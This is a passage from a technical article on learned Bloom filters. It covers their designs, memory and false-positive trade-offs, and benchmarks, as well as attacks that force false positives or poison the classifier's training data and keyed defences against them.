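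Their account of the backed-up design also contains an error that would break it. The pseudocode correctly consults the backup filter after the classifier returns no, but a later description has the lookup consult it after a yes and search the level only if both return yes. Code written to that description would miss almost every key the classifier recognises, because the backup filter does not hold those keys.

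Bloomy, a library for the programming language Elixir, includes a "learned Bloom filter" that its documentation traces to the paper by Kraska and colleagues. According to the documentation, the library returns false if the model confidently predicts that an item is absent, and checks the backup filter otherwise. Adding an item stores it in the backup filter, but the library still misses the item if the model confidently rejects it. The documentation lists slower queries and the need for training data among the drawbacks, but not missed members. A library can therefore call something a learned Bloom filter without guaranteeing that it finds every member, so users have to check what the code does after a negative prediction.

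### Using the lowest member score as the threshold

A builder can also rule out missed members without a backup filter by setting the threshold τ to the lowest score of any member, as Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii point out. They expect this to produce too many false positives unless the classifier is very good, because a single member with a very low score lowers the threshold for every item.

An example that Mitzenmacher uses for another purpose shows why lowering the threshold τ can be a poor substitute for a backup filter. The possible items are the whole numbers below one million. The list holds 500 numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 and 500 others scattered elsewhere. A classifier learns to give numbers in that range a score of about 0.5 and all others a score near 0. With τ at 0.4 and a backup filter for the 500 scattered numbers, the classifier accepts only the numbers in that range,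 about a thousandth of all items. If τ instead drops to the lowest score of any listed number, and the classifier cannot distinguish the scattered numbers from their neighbours, the filter accepts nearly everything.

The lowest-score threshold also makes the guarantee more fragile. On the phishing list, all 1.7 million addresses, rather than 765,000, would depend on the classifier repeating its output. The lowest-scoring listed address would be exactly at the threshold, so even the smallest downward rounding error would make the filter miss it.

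### Insertions and deletions

Insertions preserve the guarantee because the two-case proof also applies to new members. Mitzenmacher notes that the operator need not add a new member to the backup filter if the structure already returns yes for it, even if that yes is a false positive. This is safe as long as nobody clears bits in the backup filter.

Deletions are harder because a member that scores τ or more has no entry to remove, and the classifier will go on accepting it. Mitzenmacher notes that a deleted key becomes a false positive, which an additional structure might correct. An exact table of deleted items would work, but a second Bloom filter would have false positives of its own, causing the structure to reject some items that are still on the list.

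To delete a member from the backup filter, the operator can use a counting Bloom filter and subtract 1 at each of the item's positions. This is safe only if the item was inserted. If a member scored above τ at the build but scores below it at deletion, the software would look for it in the backup filter, where it was never inserted, and lower counters that belong to other members. Deletions can also affect a member that the operator didn't insert because the filter already gave a false positive for it. Deleting other items can reduce the counters behind that false positive to zero, and the filter would then miss the member.

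Counters also allow a design that gives up the guarantee on purpose. In *Learning Filters with Certainty*, Banoun, Menasché and Rottenstreich (2026) use the counter values to estimate how likely a yes is to be correct, since high counts are more common for members. If a missed member is α times as bad as a false positive, the rule with the lowest expected loss is to answer yes only when that probability is at least 1/(α + 1). They simulated a counting filter with 5,000 counters and 1,000 members drawn from 10,000 items. An item whose three counters all held 1 had a 34% chance of being a member. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the rule rejects these items, which include about 16% of all members. The rule accepts them once a missed member is about twice as bad as a false positive.

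After many insertions and deletions, the operator may want to retrain the classifier. The new classifier needs a new backup filter, and the operator cannot recover the listed items from the old one because its bits do not record which items set them. The operator must therefore keep the full list, if only on disk, for as long as the classifier might change.

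## Memory, false positives and speed in practice

A learned Bloom filter guarantees only that it will not miss members of the set. Its false positive rate, memory savings and speed depend on the data and the queries, and any of these can get worse even without an attacker.

### When the queries change

Unlike a conventional filter's, a learned filter's false positive rate depends on which items people query. Mitzenmacher proves that a measured rate is still a good guide if the queries keep their distribution. Let X be the rate on a test set T of non-members, and Y the rate on a later set Q of queries for non-members. If both sets are random samples from the same distribution, then for any margin ε

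Pr(|X − Y| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−ε²|T|/2) + 2e^(−ε²|Q|/2).

The proof relies on every sampled query having the same chance of a false positive, FPR_f + (1 − FPR_f) · FPR_B, so both measured rates approach that value as the samples grow. The bound is conservative. It requires about 480,000 queries in each set to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the two rates differ by less than half a percentage point, but in practice 10,000 queries are usually enough to measure a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points.

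The theorem no longer applies once later queries come from a different distribution. The backup filter's false positive rate stays the same, so any change in the overall rate comes from the classifier. A new mix of queries doesn't change the overall rate if the same share of non-members scores τ or more. Mitzenmacher warns that this is hard to guarantee for future queries.

The earlier example with whole numbers below one million shows how large the effect can be. The classifier accepts everything from 1,000 to 2,000, but only 500 of those 1,001 numbers are on the list, so the other 501 are false positives. If queries fall evenly on all 999,000 non-members, the classifier's false positive rate is 0.05%. If later queries all fall below 100,000, where there are only about 99,450 non-members, the rate rises to 0.5%. With a backup filter that also has a rate of 0.05%, the overall rate rises from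 0.1% to 0.55%. Mitzenmacher gives 0.02% for the classifier at first and 0.22% overall after the change; these figures do not follow from the set-up, though the proportional increase is the same. If every query fell between 1,000 and 2,000, every query for an unlisted number would be a false positive.

Queries that resemble members are quite likely in security work, where people check an address because it looks suspicious. In the phishing experiment, the memory saving fell from 60% to 21% when the non-members were harmless lookalikes instead of random addresses, because the threshold had to rise. A filter built for random addresses would keep the lower threshold, so if it later received lookalikes, its false positive rate would exceed the 1% target, though the published savings aren't enough to calculate by how much.

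### A filter in front of the classifier

Mitzenmacher's sandwiched learned Bloom filter is less exposed to such changes and often smaller. It places another conventional filter, built from every member, in front of the classifier. If this initial filter rejects a query, the search ends there. Otherwise the query goes to the classifier and, if its score is below τ, to the backup filter. The design still misses no member, because the initial filter passes every member on to an ordinary learned filter, which accepts them all.

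The builder has to divide the memory between the two conventional filters. Suppose they share b bits per member, with b₁ for the initial filter and b₂ for the backup. As before, q is the share of members that the classifier misses, and each extra bit per stored item multiplies a filter's false positive rate by α ≈ 0.6185. The initial filter's rate is then α^b₁ and the backup filter's is α^(b₂/q). A non-member has to pass the initial filter and then get a yes from either the classifier or the backup, so

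FPR = α^b₁ · [FPR_f + (1 − FPR_f) · α^(b₂/q)].

Bits in the initial filter reduce both terms in the brackets. Bits in the backup reduce only the second term, but they reduce it faster, because the backup holds fewer items. The first bits therefore belong in the backup. To find where that stops being true, substitute b − b₁ for b₂ and set the derivative with respect to b₁ to zero. The result is

α^(b₂/q) = FPR_f / [(1 − FPR_f) · (1/q − 1)].

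The total budget b does not appear in this condition, so the backup has a fixed best size, and every bit beyond that should go to the initial filter.

If a classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and misses half the members, the right-hand side is 1/99. The backup then needs 9.6 bits for each item it stores, or 4.8 bits per member of the whole list. Mitzenmacher instead gives about 6 bits per member, and uses that value to calculate overall false positive rates of 0.50% with a budget of 8 bits per member and 0.19% with 10. Using 4.8 bits for the backup gives the lower rates in the last column. The budgets in the table exclude the classifier's own size.

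| Bits per member | Conventional filter | Plain learned filter | Sandwiched filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.14% | 1.05% | 0.43% |
| 10 | 0.82% | 1.01% | 0.16% |

At 10 bits per member, the plain learned filter does worse than a conventional one even if its classifier takes no memory, because its false positive rate cannot fall below the classifier's 1% unless the builder raises the threshold. The sandwiched filter does not have this limit. It does better than a conventional filter of the same total size as long as its classifier takes less than 3.36 bits per member. This maximum is the same for any total size large enough to include an initial filter.

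The initial filter also limits the damage when queries change. Its hash functions scatter lookalikes and random items in the same way, so the overall false positive rate cannot exceed α^b₁, however badly the classifier does on the new queries. A plain learned filter has no such ceiling. In the example, the ceiling is 21% at 8 bits and 8% at 10 bits, which are both poor rates.

Whether an initial filter saves memory depends on the classifier and its threshold. For the phishing classifier at the 1% target, the formula gives a best backup size of 5.8 bits per listed address. The backup filter already used about 6.1 bits, so an initial filter would have had only a quarter of a bit per address and changed almost nothing. *Adaptive Learned Bloom Filter (Ada-BF)* (Dai and Shrivastava, 2019) reports the same limit for about 80,000 malicious web addresses. At every memory budget tested, the best backup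 size was larger than the whole budget, so the sandwiched filter became a plain learned Bloom filter with no initial filter. Sandwiching did help in the paper's second experiment, on virus files, once the budget was large enough.

### Using the whole score

A single threshold discards much of the information in the classifier's scores. With τ at 0.5, items that score 0.49 and 0.01 are treated the same, although the first is far more likely to be a member. Dai and Shrivastava's Ada-BF varies the strictness of the check with the score.

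1. Divide the range of scores into groups.
2. Assign each group a number of hash functions, with the most for the lowest scores and one fewer for each group above. By default the top group gets none, so its items receive an immediate yes.
3. Insert every member into one shared bit array, using the number of hash functions for its group.
4. To answer a query, compute the score, find the group and check that number of positions.

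If a share ρ of the array's bits are 1s, a non-member in a group with K_j hash functions produces a false positive with probability ρ^K_j. The overall false positive rate is the sum of p_j · ρ^K_j over the groups, where p_j is the share of non-members in group j. Most non-members have low scores, so the filter checks them with the most hash functions. It uses few hash functions for high-scoring items, which include most members, so those members set few bits and keep ρ low for every group.

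Choosing every group boundary freely would take too long, so Dai and Shrivastava make each group hold c times as many non-members as the group above it. Each higher group also uses one fewer hash function, which doubles its false positive rate when the array is half full. With c near 2, each group therefore adds about the same number of false positives. The builder only has to search over c and the largest and smallest numbers of hash functions.

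On the malicious addresses, Ada-BF gave 81% fewer false positives than the plain learned filter when each had 500 kilobits of memory in addition to the classifier. To reach a false positive rate of about 0.9%, Ada-BF needed 200 kilobits and the plain filter needed more than 350. A mediocre classifier can still produce useful scores. This one was right 93% of the time, on data where always answering "harmless" would be right 84% of the time.

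Vaidya, Kraska and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioned Learned Bloom Filters*, replace the tuning rule with a calculated optimum. They give each score region its own backup filter and ask how strict each filter should be. Let g_i be the share of members in region i, h_i the share of non-member queries, and f_i the false positive rate of the region's filter. The total rate, the sum of h_i · f_i, must equal a target F. Relaxing f_i by a small percentage saves memory in proportion to g_i and adds false positives in proportion to h_i · f_i. At the optimum, this exchange must be equally good in every region, or the builder could gain by relaxing one filter and tightening another. It follows that

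f_i = F · g_i / h_i.

Here is an invented example with three regions and a target of 1%.

| Scores | Members | Non-member queries | Filter's false positive rate | Bits per stored member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.11% | 14.2 |
| Middle | 30% | 9% | 3.3% | 7.1 |
| High | 60% | 1% | 60% | 1.1 |

The three filters together take 4.2 bits per listed item, plus the memory for the classifier, compared with 9.6 bits for a conventional filter. A plain learned filter could not set its threshold at the bottom of the high region, because the 1% of non-members scoring above it would use up the entire false positive target.

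The number of bits the partitioned design saves per member, before subtracting the classifier's size, is 1.44 times the sum of g_i · log2(g_i/h_i). This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. It does not depend on the target F, so the design saves the same number of bits per member at a strict target as at a lenient one, as long as every region has a filter.

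To place the boundaries, the builder divides the range of scores into perhaps 1,000 narrow strips and counts the members and non-members in each. Dynamic programming then finds the boundaries with the largest divergence, building the best division of many strips from the best divisions of fewer. If the formula gives a region a false positive rate above 1, that region gets no filter and accepts everything, and the builder recalculates the rates for the other regions. Vaidya and colleagues handle this case by repeating the search for every possible lower edge of the top region, so the computing time grows with the cube of the number of strips. *Fast Partitioned Learned Bloom Filter* (2023) gives a faster algorithm that builds the same structure.

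The sandwiched filter is in effect a partitioned filter with two regions. For the earlier classifier at 8 bits per member, the formula gives false positive rates of 21% above the threshold and 0.2% below it, the same as the sandwiched filter's. The partitioned filter is slower because it runs the classifier on every query. Vaidya and colleagues suggest moving the largest regional rate into an initial filter. In the three-region example, an initial filter with a rate of 60% would reject 40% of unlisted items before the classifier ran, with no extra memory.

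In experiments at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the sandwiched filter needed 3.3 times as much memory as the partitioned one for malicious web addresses, and Ada-BF needed 2.5 times as much. For malware files, where the classifier was weaker, the ratios were only 1.2 and 1.1. The partitioned filter achieved most of its benefit with four to six regions.

A finer division also depends more on the measured mix of queries. If high-scoring items in the three-region example rise from 1% of non-member queries to 10%, and the share of low-scoring items falls by the same amount, the overall false positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. Nearly all of these false positives come from the lenient filter in the high region.

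### Designs from 2025 and 2026

The cascaded learned Bloom filter by Sato and Matsui is designed to reduce query time as well as memory use. It alternates small conventional filters with small models. If any filter reports that an item is absent, the query ends. If a model's score is high enough, one more filter makes the final decision. Otherwise, the query moves to the next stage. The last stage is a partitioned filter. The builder inserts each member into every filter along its path, so the design misses no member as long as the models give each member the same scores at query time as they did during construction.

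The cascade used up to 17% less memory than the best partitioned filter with the same false positive rate. It also rejected non-members up to 65 times as fast, or up to 14.6 times as fast with the standard choice of decision trees. The benefit is greatest when members are easy to recognise. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the cascade took 3.3 kB for one set of network attacks, while a conventional filter took 1,684 kB. Learned filters are slow to build. The simpler sandwiched filter took 180 to 1.1 million times as long to build as a conventional one, and the cascade took slightly longer. Sato and Matsui recommend learned filters for lists that change slowly. The cascade needs a model made of many small parts, so it cannot directly use a single large neural network.

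Sato and Matsui tested two other designs from 2025. The ensemble learned Bloom filter by Lin and Chen selects a subset of small models and gives each a share of the backup memory. Gama, by Shang and colleagues, searches for the best division of memory between the model and the filters. Gama used about as little memory as the cascade but took up to 25 times as long to reject a non-member. The ensemble filter sometimes used more memory than a partitioned filter, partly because its thresholds are fixed.

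In June 2026, Banoun and colleagues proposed four designs around a counting Bloom filter, whose counters indicate how far to trust a positive answer. The first replaces the backup filter with a counting filter and accepts a low-scoring item only if its counters indicate that membership is likely enough. The second adds an initial Bloom filter and uses the classifier's score as the starting probability of membership, which the counters then raise or lower. The third works like the second but accepts high-scoring items immediately. The fourth uses one counting filter before and after the classifier, and gives the classifier the counter values as input.

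All four designs can miss members, as Banoun and colleagues acknowledge, and in the last three a poor classifier makes this worse. In the example filter described earlier, the 34% chance of membership for an item whose three counters all hold 1 is based on a starting probability of 10%. If the classifier scores the item at 0.03, the chance drops to about 13%, and the filter should accept it only if a missed member is at least seven times as bad as a false positive. The second design rejects any member that scores exactly 0, whatever its counters hold. Banoun and colleagues derive formulas for the false positive rates but do not benchmark the designs, so their practical advantage is unknown.

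### Stacked and adaptive filters

A filter can also use knowledge about the queries without a classifier. A stacked filter uses a sample of past queries to find popular non-members, which are items that are queried often but aren't on the list. Its first layer is a conventional filter that holds the whole list. The second layer holds the popular non-members that the first layer wrongly accepts, and the third holds the members that the second layer wrongly matches. Further layers continue to alternate between non-members and members.

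Suppose the first layer returns a false yes for a popular harmless page. The second layer matches the page, and the third usually returns no, which makes the final answer no. A member also passes the first layer. If the second layer doesn't match it, the filter returns yes. If the second layer matches it by accident, the filter still returns yes because the third layer holds it. Stacking therefore removes common false positives without missing members, but the builder has to know which non-members are popular.

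An adaptive filter corrects false positives while it runs. Sabale and colleagues describe the adaptive quotient filter, which stores a short fingerprint of each member, taken from the first bits of its hash. A false positive occurs when a non-member has the same fingerprint as a member. The application discovers the error when it looks the item up in the full database. The filter then retrieves the member's full hash and lengthens its stored fingerprint so that the non-member no longer matches. The member still matches because the added bits come from its own hash.

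An adaptive filter needs a map from fingerprints back to the original items so that it can find the member behind a fingerprint. The map holds the entire list, so it normally stays on disk, where the database itself can serve as the map. In return, the filter offers a bound on false positives that no learned filter does. In any sequence of N queries for non-members, repeated or not, the number of false positives is at most proportional to εN with high probability, where ε is the false positive rate the designer chose.

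### The 2026 comparison

In February 2026, Sabale and colleagues published the first direct comparison of learned, stacked and adaptive filters. They tested two learned designs, Ada-BF and the fast partitioned filter, and left out the plain and sandwiched ones because earlier studies had found them weaker. For each dataset, all the filters had the same total size, which included the learned filters' classifier but apparently not the adaptive filter's map.

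| Dataset | Members | All items | Accuracy of the decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web addresses | 55,681 | 162,798 | 96% |
| Malware files (Ember) | 400,000 | 800,000 | 97% |
| Web blocklist (Shalla) | 2,926,705 | 3,905,928 | 71% |
| Network traffic (Caida) | 1,196,194 | 8,493,974 | 97% |

The classifier was a decision tree trained on all the members and 30% of the non-members. The test queries came from the whole dataset, including the non-members used for training, so the results may slightly overstate the learned filters' performance. The stacked filter received the first quarter of the queries with their correct answers, and the adaptive filter received feedback after each false positive.

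The learned filters did best when the queries resembled the training data. When each item was queried exactly once, the partitioned filter had the lowest false positive rates, up to about 100 times lower than the other designs. The adaptive filter behaved much like a conventional filter in this test because its corrections help little when no query repeats. With 10 million queries drawn evenly from the dataset, the learned filters' rates barely changed, while the adaptive filter's rates began to approach them as queries repeated and its corrections took effect.

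In the skewed test, the item in position i of a shuffled list was queried with probability proportional to 1/i^1.5. As the learned filters received more memory, their false positive rates could swing from 1% to over 40%, and some runs came close to zero. Sabale and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that a learned filter repeats each time a popular item returns. The query distribution supports this explanation, since the most popular item alone receives about 38% of all queries and the next one about 14%. If the most popular item is unlisted, the false positive rate depends mainly on whether a newly trained classifier happens to get that item right. Stacked and adaptive filters had consistently low rates because a stacked filter can store such an item in advance and an adaptive filter corrects it after one mistake.

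In a further test, the researchers recorded the false positives from the first 5 million queries and replayed them among the next 5 million, with replays making up between 2% and 10% of all queries. They call this test adversarial, but it requires no knowledge of the classifier. The adaptive filter's false positive rate stayed low, up to 1,000 times lower than the others. The learned and stacked filters had almost identical results, as expected, because a filter that never changes gives the same wrong answer to every replay. If 10% of queries are replays, its false positive rate must be above 10%. A conventional Bloom filter would do no better, so the test shows the value of correcting errors rather than a weakness specific to learned filters.

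For the changing workload, the researchers replaced a fifth of the members with former non-members after every million queries until none of the original members remained, then reversed the process. They left out the Shalla dataset because it has too few non-members. After each change, they rebuilt every filter and retrained the classifiers. Retraining greatly improved the learned filters on the network traffic but generally made them worse on the web addresses and malware. Without retraining, their false positive rates were sometimes about 1,000 times the adaptive filter's. The adaptive filter's rate jumped after each change and then fell quickly. The stacked filter's rate stayed even lower, but it received the new query distribution each time.

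This is a harsh test for a classifier because it adds harmless addresses to the set, so the features of a malicious address gradually stop indicating membership. New entries on a real blocklist are more likely to resemble the old ones, so the result applies best to lists whose membership depends little on the items' features.

### The cost of running a classifier

Sabale and colleagues also measured speed. Most earlier work on learned filters had computed the classifier's scores in advance and ignored speed. Queries to the learned filters took up to 10,000 times as long as queries to the non-learned filters, and running the classifier took nearly all of that time. The partitioned filter took at least 100 times as long to build as the stacked and adaptive filters. These times exclude turning a raw address into features, which would slow the learned filters further.

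The learned filters, however, ran in Python, which is usually much slower than the C used for the adaptive filter or the C++ used for the stacked filter. The researchers used the original developers' code to avoid bias. They argue that language alone cannot explain the speed gap, because the classifier took orders of magnitude longer than the backup filters. But the classifier was also called from Python, one query at a time, so this comparison does not separate the time taken by the model from the overhead of Python.

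Results from C++ code suggest that much of the gap is avoidable. On one network dataset, Sato and Matsui's cascade rejected a non-member in 30 nanoseconds on average. Extra tuning reduced this to 20 nanoseconds but lengthened the build from 90 seconds to 1,800. The two sets of times are not directly comparable, because the hardware was different and part of the cascade's speed comes from the filters that reject most queries early.

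How much delay is acceptable depends on how much time a false positive wastes. Sato and Matsui give the average time for a non-member as roughly t + f · T, where t is the time the filter takes to reject it, f is the false positive rate and T is the time for the full lookup. If a lookup takes 100 microseconds, a learned filter that cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% saves 0.9 microseconds per query on average. A classifier that adds 30 nanoseconds is therefore well worth running, but one that adds a millisecond makes the system far slower than having no filter.

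The online gaming platform Roblox uses a learned filter in batch jobs, where a slow classifier matters less. *How Roblox Reduces Spark Join Query Costs*, by Mangal, Roy and colleagues, describes jobs that match records of recent activity with a much larger table of users or games. Only about 30% of the entries in the large table have a match, but an ordinary job sends the whole table across the network. Roblox builds a sandwiched learned filter from the keys in the activity records and uses it to discard most of the unmatched rows before sending the table. A false positive sends one unnecessary row, which the job discards later.

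User numbers have no pattern that a classifier could learn, so the engineers used other columns as features. A user's language, for example, helps predict whether that user appears in records from games in that language. These columns can change, so the build and the later scan must read the same version of them, or the filter could drop a matching row. Unfamiliar queries are not a problem here, because the large table contains every item the job will look up, and the builder can sample non-members from it.

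Over two weeks and five production workloads, the learned filters cut daily costs by 25% on average, including the cost of training the models and building the filters. Evaluating the filter used extra processor time, but later steps had much less data to handle. In one comparison, the job moved about 80% less data between machines. These figures are relative to a job with no filter, so a conventional Bloom filter would have achieved part of the saving. Mangal and colleagues had hesitated to use one because it would have added 15% to 25% to the memory needed on each machine. At the same false positive rate, their learned filters were 17% to 42% smaller than conventional ones.

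## Attackers who force false positives, and filters that resist them

Changes in traffic can raise a learned filter's false positive rate, and an attacker can raise it on purpose. Conventional Bloom filters have this weakness too, because the formula for their false positive rate assumes that nobody chooses queries based on earlier answers. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) describes two systems in which an attacker could choose queries this way.

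One example is a mail server that keeps an allowlist of known senders in a Bloom filter and marks all other mail as spam. A spammer can send test messages to their own account to see which sender addresses get through. New addresses cost money and the server soon blocks abused ones, so the spammer wants to find many working addresses with few tests. Another is a web proxy that uses a filter to record which pages are in its disk cache. A false positive makes the proxy search a slow disk for a page that isn't there. The attacker never sees the filter's answers but can infer them from response times, and can then request many pages that trigger useless searches. Almashaqbeh and colleagues report that crafted false positives can also slow database lookups, by up to eight times in RocksDB, Meta's storage engine, and up to two times in Google's LevelDB.

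### A game between attacker and filter

Naor and Yogev define resistance to such attacks through a game.

1. The attacker chooses the list K.
2. The builder constructs a filter for K, using random choices that the attacker cannot see.
3. The attacker makes up to t queries, choosing each one after seeing the answers to those before it.
4. The attacker names a new item, which must not be on the list or among the earlier queries, and wins if the filter answers yes.

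A filter is resilient if no attacker with realistic computing power wins with probability above ε, the false positive rate the designer intended. The attacker knows the whole list, so a resilient filter does not depend on keeping the list secret. The game does not cover an attacker who repeats a false positive that has already worked. Adaptive filters address that problem.

An exact table of the list is resilient because it has no false positives, but it takes far more memory than a filter. Naor and Yogev proved that a filter can be resilient and still save memory if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, although most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

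Resilience requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a procedure takes a list and the builder's random choices, builds the filter, and outputs its answers to a series of random items. If every procedure were easy to reverse, an attacker could query the real filter on random items and work backwards to a list and random choices that would have given the same answers. The attacker could use these to build a copy that agrees with the real filter on every item tested. After enough queries, the copy would also agree on nearly all other items, because a compact filter has a limited number of possible states, and a state that behaved very differently would be unlikely to match so many answers by chance. The attacker could then search the copy for a false positive without querying the real filter again.

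The other half of the proof gives a practical defence. Before inserting or looking up an item, the software applies a pseudorandom permutation, which scrambles items one-to-one under a secret key. Without the key, no realistic attacker can distinguish the result from a random shuffle. The standard cipher AES is designed to behave this way. The filter still recognises every member, because the software scrambles each one identically when it builds the filter and when it answers a query. Choosing items carefully no longer helps the attacker, since any new item reaches the filter as an effectively random string. The chance of a false positive is then ε plus a negligible amount.

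The defence adds only the key, typically 128 bits, to the filter's memory. Many processors have built-in instructions for AES, and Naor and Yogev used them to write a resilient filter that ran essentially as fast as an unprotected one. They also designed a filter that resists attackers with unlimited computing power and needs no one-way functions, but its memory grows with the number of queries it must withstand.

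### A high score bypasses the backup filter

The builder of a learned Bloom filter can protect the backup filter with a key in the same way, but this helps only with items that score below τ. The filter reports any item that scores τ or more as a member without checking the backup filter, so an attacker only has to find non-members that the classifier scores that highly. Scrambling items before they reach the classifier would not work either, because it would remove the resemblance between members that the classifier needs to learn.

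Reviriego, Hernández and colleagues were the first to study this weakness, in *Learned Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2021). They used 485,730 web addresses, and the list consisted of the malicious ones, about 80,000. The classifier, a random forest with a threshold of 0.86, missed 14,065 malicious addresses, which went into the backup filter. The learned filter took 768,000 bits in total and had a false positive rate of 0.15%, whereas a conventional filter of the same size would have had a rate of 1%.

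The backup filter had about 44 bits for each address it held. If well tuned, it would wrongly match fewer than one in a billion unlisted addresses. Practically every false positive must therefore have come from the classifier, so a keyed backup filter would have prevented almost none of them.

Reviriego and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. One knows nothing about the classifier and sees only the filter's answers. This attacker starts from an address the filter accepts and makes small random changes to it. Classifiers tend to give similar scores to similar inputs, so the filter is likely to accept the altered address too, although it is almost certainly not on the list. The filter accepted 92% of the altered addresses, and 99.3% at a lower threshold of 0.58.

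The other attacker knows how the classifier works and alters harmless addresses by changing the features that most affect the score. The filter accepted 99.2% of 1,000 altered addresses with the threshold at 0.58, but only 7.5% with the threshold at 0.86. A stricter threshold therefore defended well against this manipulation, but it barely hindered the attacker who knew nothing about the model.

With these success rates, an attacker needs far fewer queries. Against a conventional filter with a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who tries items at random needs about 100,000 queries to collect 1,000 false positives, and an operator might notice that many. Against a learned filter, an attacker who alters accepted addresses needs about 1,100. The operator of a conventional filter can also change its set of false positives by choosing new hash functions. Reviriego and colleagues expect retraining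 a learned filter to help much less, because the new classifier would probably score the same addresses highly.

On a blocklist, most of these false positives do little direct harm. Nobody is likely to visit a randomly altered phishing address, and Reviriego and colleagues acknowledge that some operators might even want to block it. They are more concerned that a flood of false alarms could overload the logs or distract staff from another attack. The same weakness is more serious on an allowlist, because each false positive lets through something that isn't on the list.

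They suggest two defences but test neither. One is to monitor the share of queries that get a yes and switch to a conventional filter when it rises sharply. This works only if few queries in normal traffic are for members, and if the operator has a conventional filter ready or can build one quickly. The other is to add a second backup filter for items with high scores, so that a high score alone no longer produces a yes.

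In the experiment by Reviriego and colleagues, the existing backup filter had enough memory to supply the second filter, though they expect the second filter to need extra memory. The classifier recognised 65,917 malicious addresses. A Bloom filter for these with a false positive rate of 10% would need about 316,000 bits. Taking that memory from the existing backup filter would leave it with almost 22 bits per address and a false positive rate of about 0.003%. By this arithmetic, the attacker who knows nothing about the model would succeed about 9% of the time instead of 92%. The false positive rate on ordinary queries would also fall, from 0.15% to about 0.02%.

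### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant misleading examples in the classifier's training data before the filter is built. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020) was the first study of such poisoning attacks on learned indexes, which predict a key's position in a sorted file. A planted key shifts the position of every key after it, so a single key can affect many predictions. A learned Bloom filter does not predict positions, but its classifier also learns from data that an attacker may be able to influence, such as a blocklist that accepts reports from the public.

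*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Learned Bloom Filters for Malicious URL Detection* (2025) found in tests on real web addresses that poisoned data can make learned filters misidentify them. It proposes a Defensive Learned Bloom Filter, which reduces the effect of the poisoning and outperforms several other learned designs. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) lists poisoning as one of three known kinds of attack on learned Bloom filters. The other two are attacks that alter known positives and side-channel attacks, which exploit indirect clues such as response times.

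A poisoned classifier can increase memory use or false positives, but it causes no missed members as long as the builder scores the complete list after training. The phishing experiment in *The Case for Learned Index Structures* shows how large these increases are.

In that experiment, the classifier missed 935,000 of the 1.7 million phishing addresses, and the backup filter stored these in 1.29 MB with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose that poisoning makes the classifier miss every phishing address. If the backup filter stays the same size, it now has 6.07 bits for each address instead of about 11. The best number of hash functions for this load is four, which gives a false positive rate of

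(1 − e^(−4/6.07))^4 ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4%. If the builder keeps the eight hash functions that suited the smaller load, they fill too much of the array with 1s and the rate reaches 8.3%. Either way, the filter still finds every phishing address.

The classifier also adds false positives. If it still accepts 0.5% of harmless addresses, the overall rate with four hash functions is about 5.9%, compared with a target of 1%. A conventional filter with the same total memory would have a rate of 5.2%, so the poisoned filter performs slightly worse than one with no classifier. The builder could keep the backup filter's rate at 0.5% by enlarging that filter to 2.34 MB, but a conventional filter that meets the 1% target needs only 2.04 MB.

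Such crude poisoning is easy to detect, since the builder counts the missed members anyway and would see their share jump from 55% to 100%. A subtler attacker might leave that share unchanged and train the classifier to give high scores to a few chosen harmless sites. Setting the threshold on clean validation data limits how many harmless addresses the classifier accepts, but not which ones. If one of them is a popular site, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% could block a large part of the traffic.

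### Keyed filters behind both outcomes

Almashaqbeh and colleagues developed the idea of a second backup filter into a design with a security proof, which they presented at the cryptography conference ASIACRYPT in 2025. The design, called PRP-LBF, combines a pseudorandom permutation (PRP) with a learned Bloom filter (LBF). The classifier no longer accepts any item by itself, and its score only determines which of two Bloom filters checks the item.

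1. The builder trains the classifier, sets τ and scores every member.
2. Members that score τ or more are scrambled with one secret key and inserted into filter A.
3. Members that score below τ are scrambled with another secret key and inserted into filter B.
4. To answer a query, the software scores the item, scrambles it with the key for that side of the threshold, and returns the answer of the corresponding filter.

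Let a and b be the false positive rates of the two filters. For ordinary queries, the overall rate is

FPR = FPR_f · a + (1 − FPR_f) · b.

In a plain learned filter, a is effectively 1. An attacker can make FPR_f irrelevant by choosing only items with high scores or only items with low ones. But in the keyed design, every query still has to pass a keyed filter, so the attacker's chance of a false positive with any new item is at most the larger of a and b, plus a negligible amount.

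The proof allows the attacker to choose the list, query the filter, and run the procedures that build filters, select training data and train classifiers. Only the two keys stay secret. If filter A used a truly random shuffle instead of its keyed permutation, earlier answers would reveal nothing useful about where a new item will land, so no strategy could find new false positives more often than A's rate a allows. Using the keyed permutation cannot noticeably change the attacker's success, because a noticeable change would give a way to distinguish the permutation from a random shuffle, which is assumed to be infeasible. The attacker therefore cannot noticeably beat rate a against the real filter either. The same argument applies to filter B, and every query goes to one of the two.

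The bound does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. It holds even if an attacker knows the full model or has poisoned its training data. Altering an accepted address does not help the attacker either. The altered address may get a similar score and go to the same filter, but the permutation turns it into an unrelated string.

The keys must stay secret, which limits where an operator can use the design. Almashaqbeh and colleagues mention that web browsers, including Chrome, once used a Bloom filter to warn users about malicious addresses. If a browser keeps both the filter and its keys on the user's computer, an attacker can install the browser and extract the keys. The protection is more plausible when the filter runs on a server that returns only the filter's answers.

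The proof also assumes that the list is fixed. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) describes a stronger attacker model for conventional filters, in which the attacker can also insert items and read the bit array. A public reporting form could let an attacker insert items into a blocklist. Almashaqbeh and colleagues leave the design of learned filters that resist hostile insertions to future work.

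### What the protection costs

The proof turns an ordinary learned filter into PRP-LBF by adding another filter as large as the existing backup. If the learned filter takes m bits, of which m_C are for the backup, the protected version takes

m + m_C + 2λ

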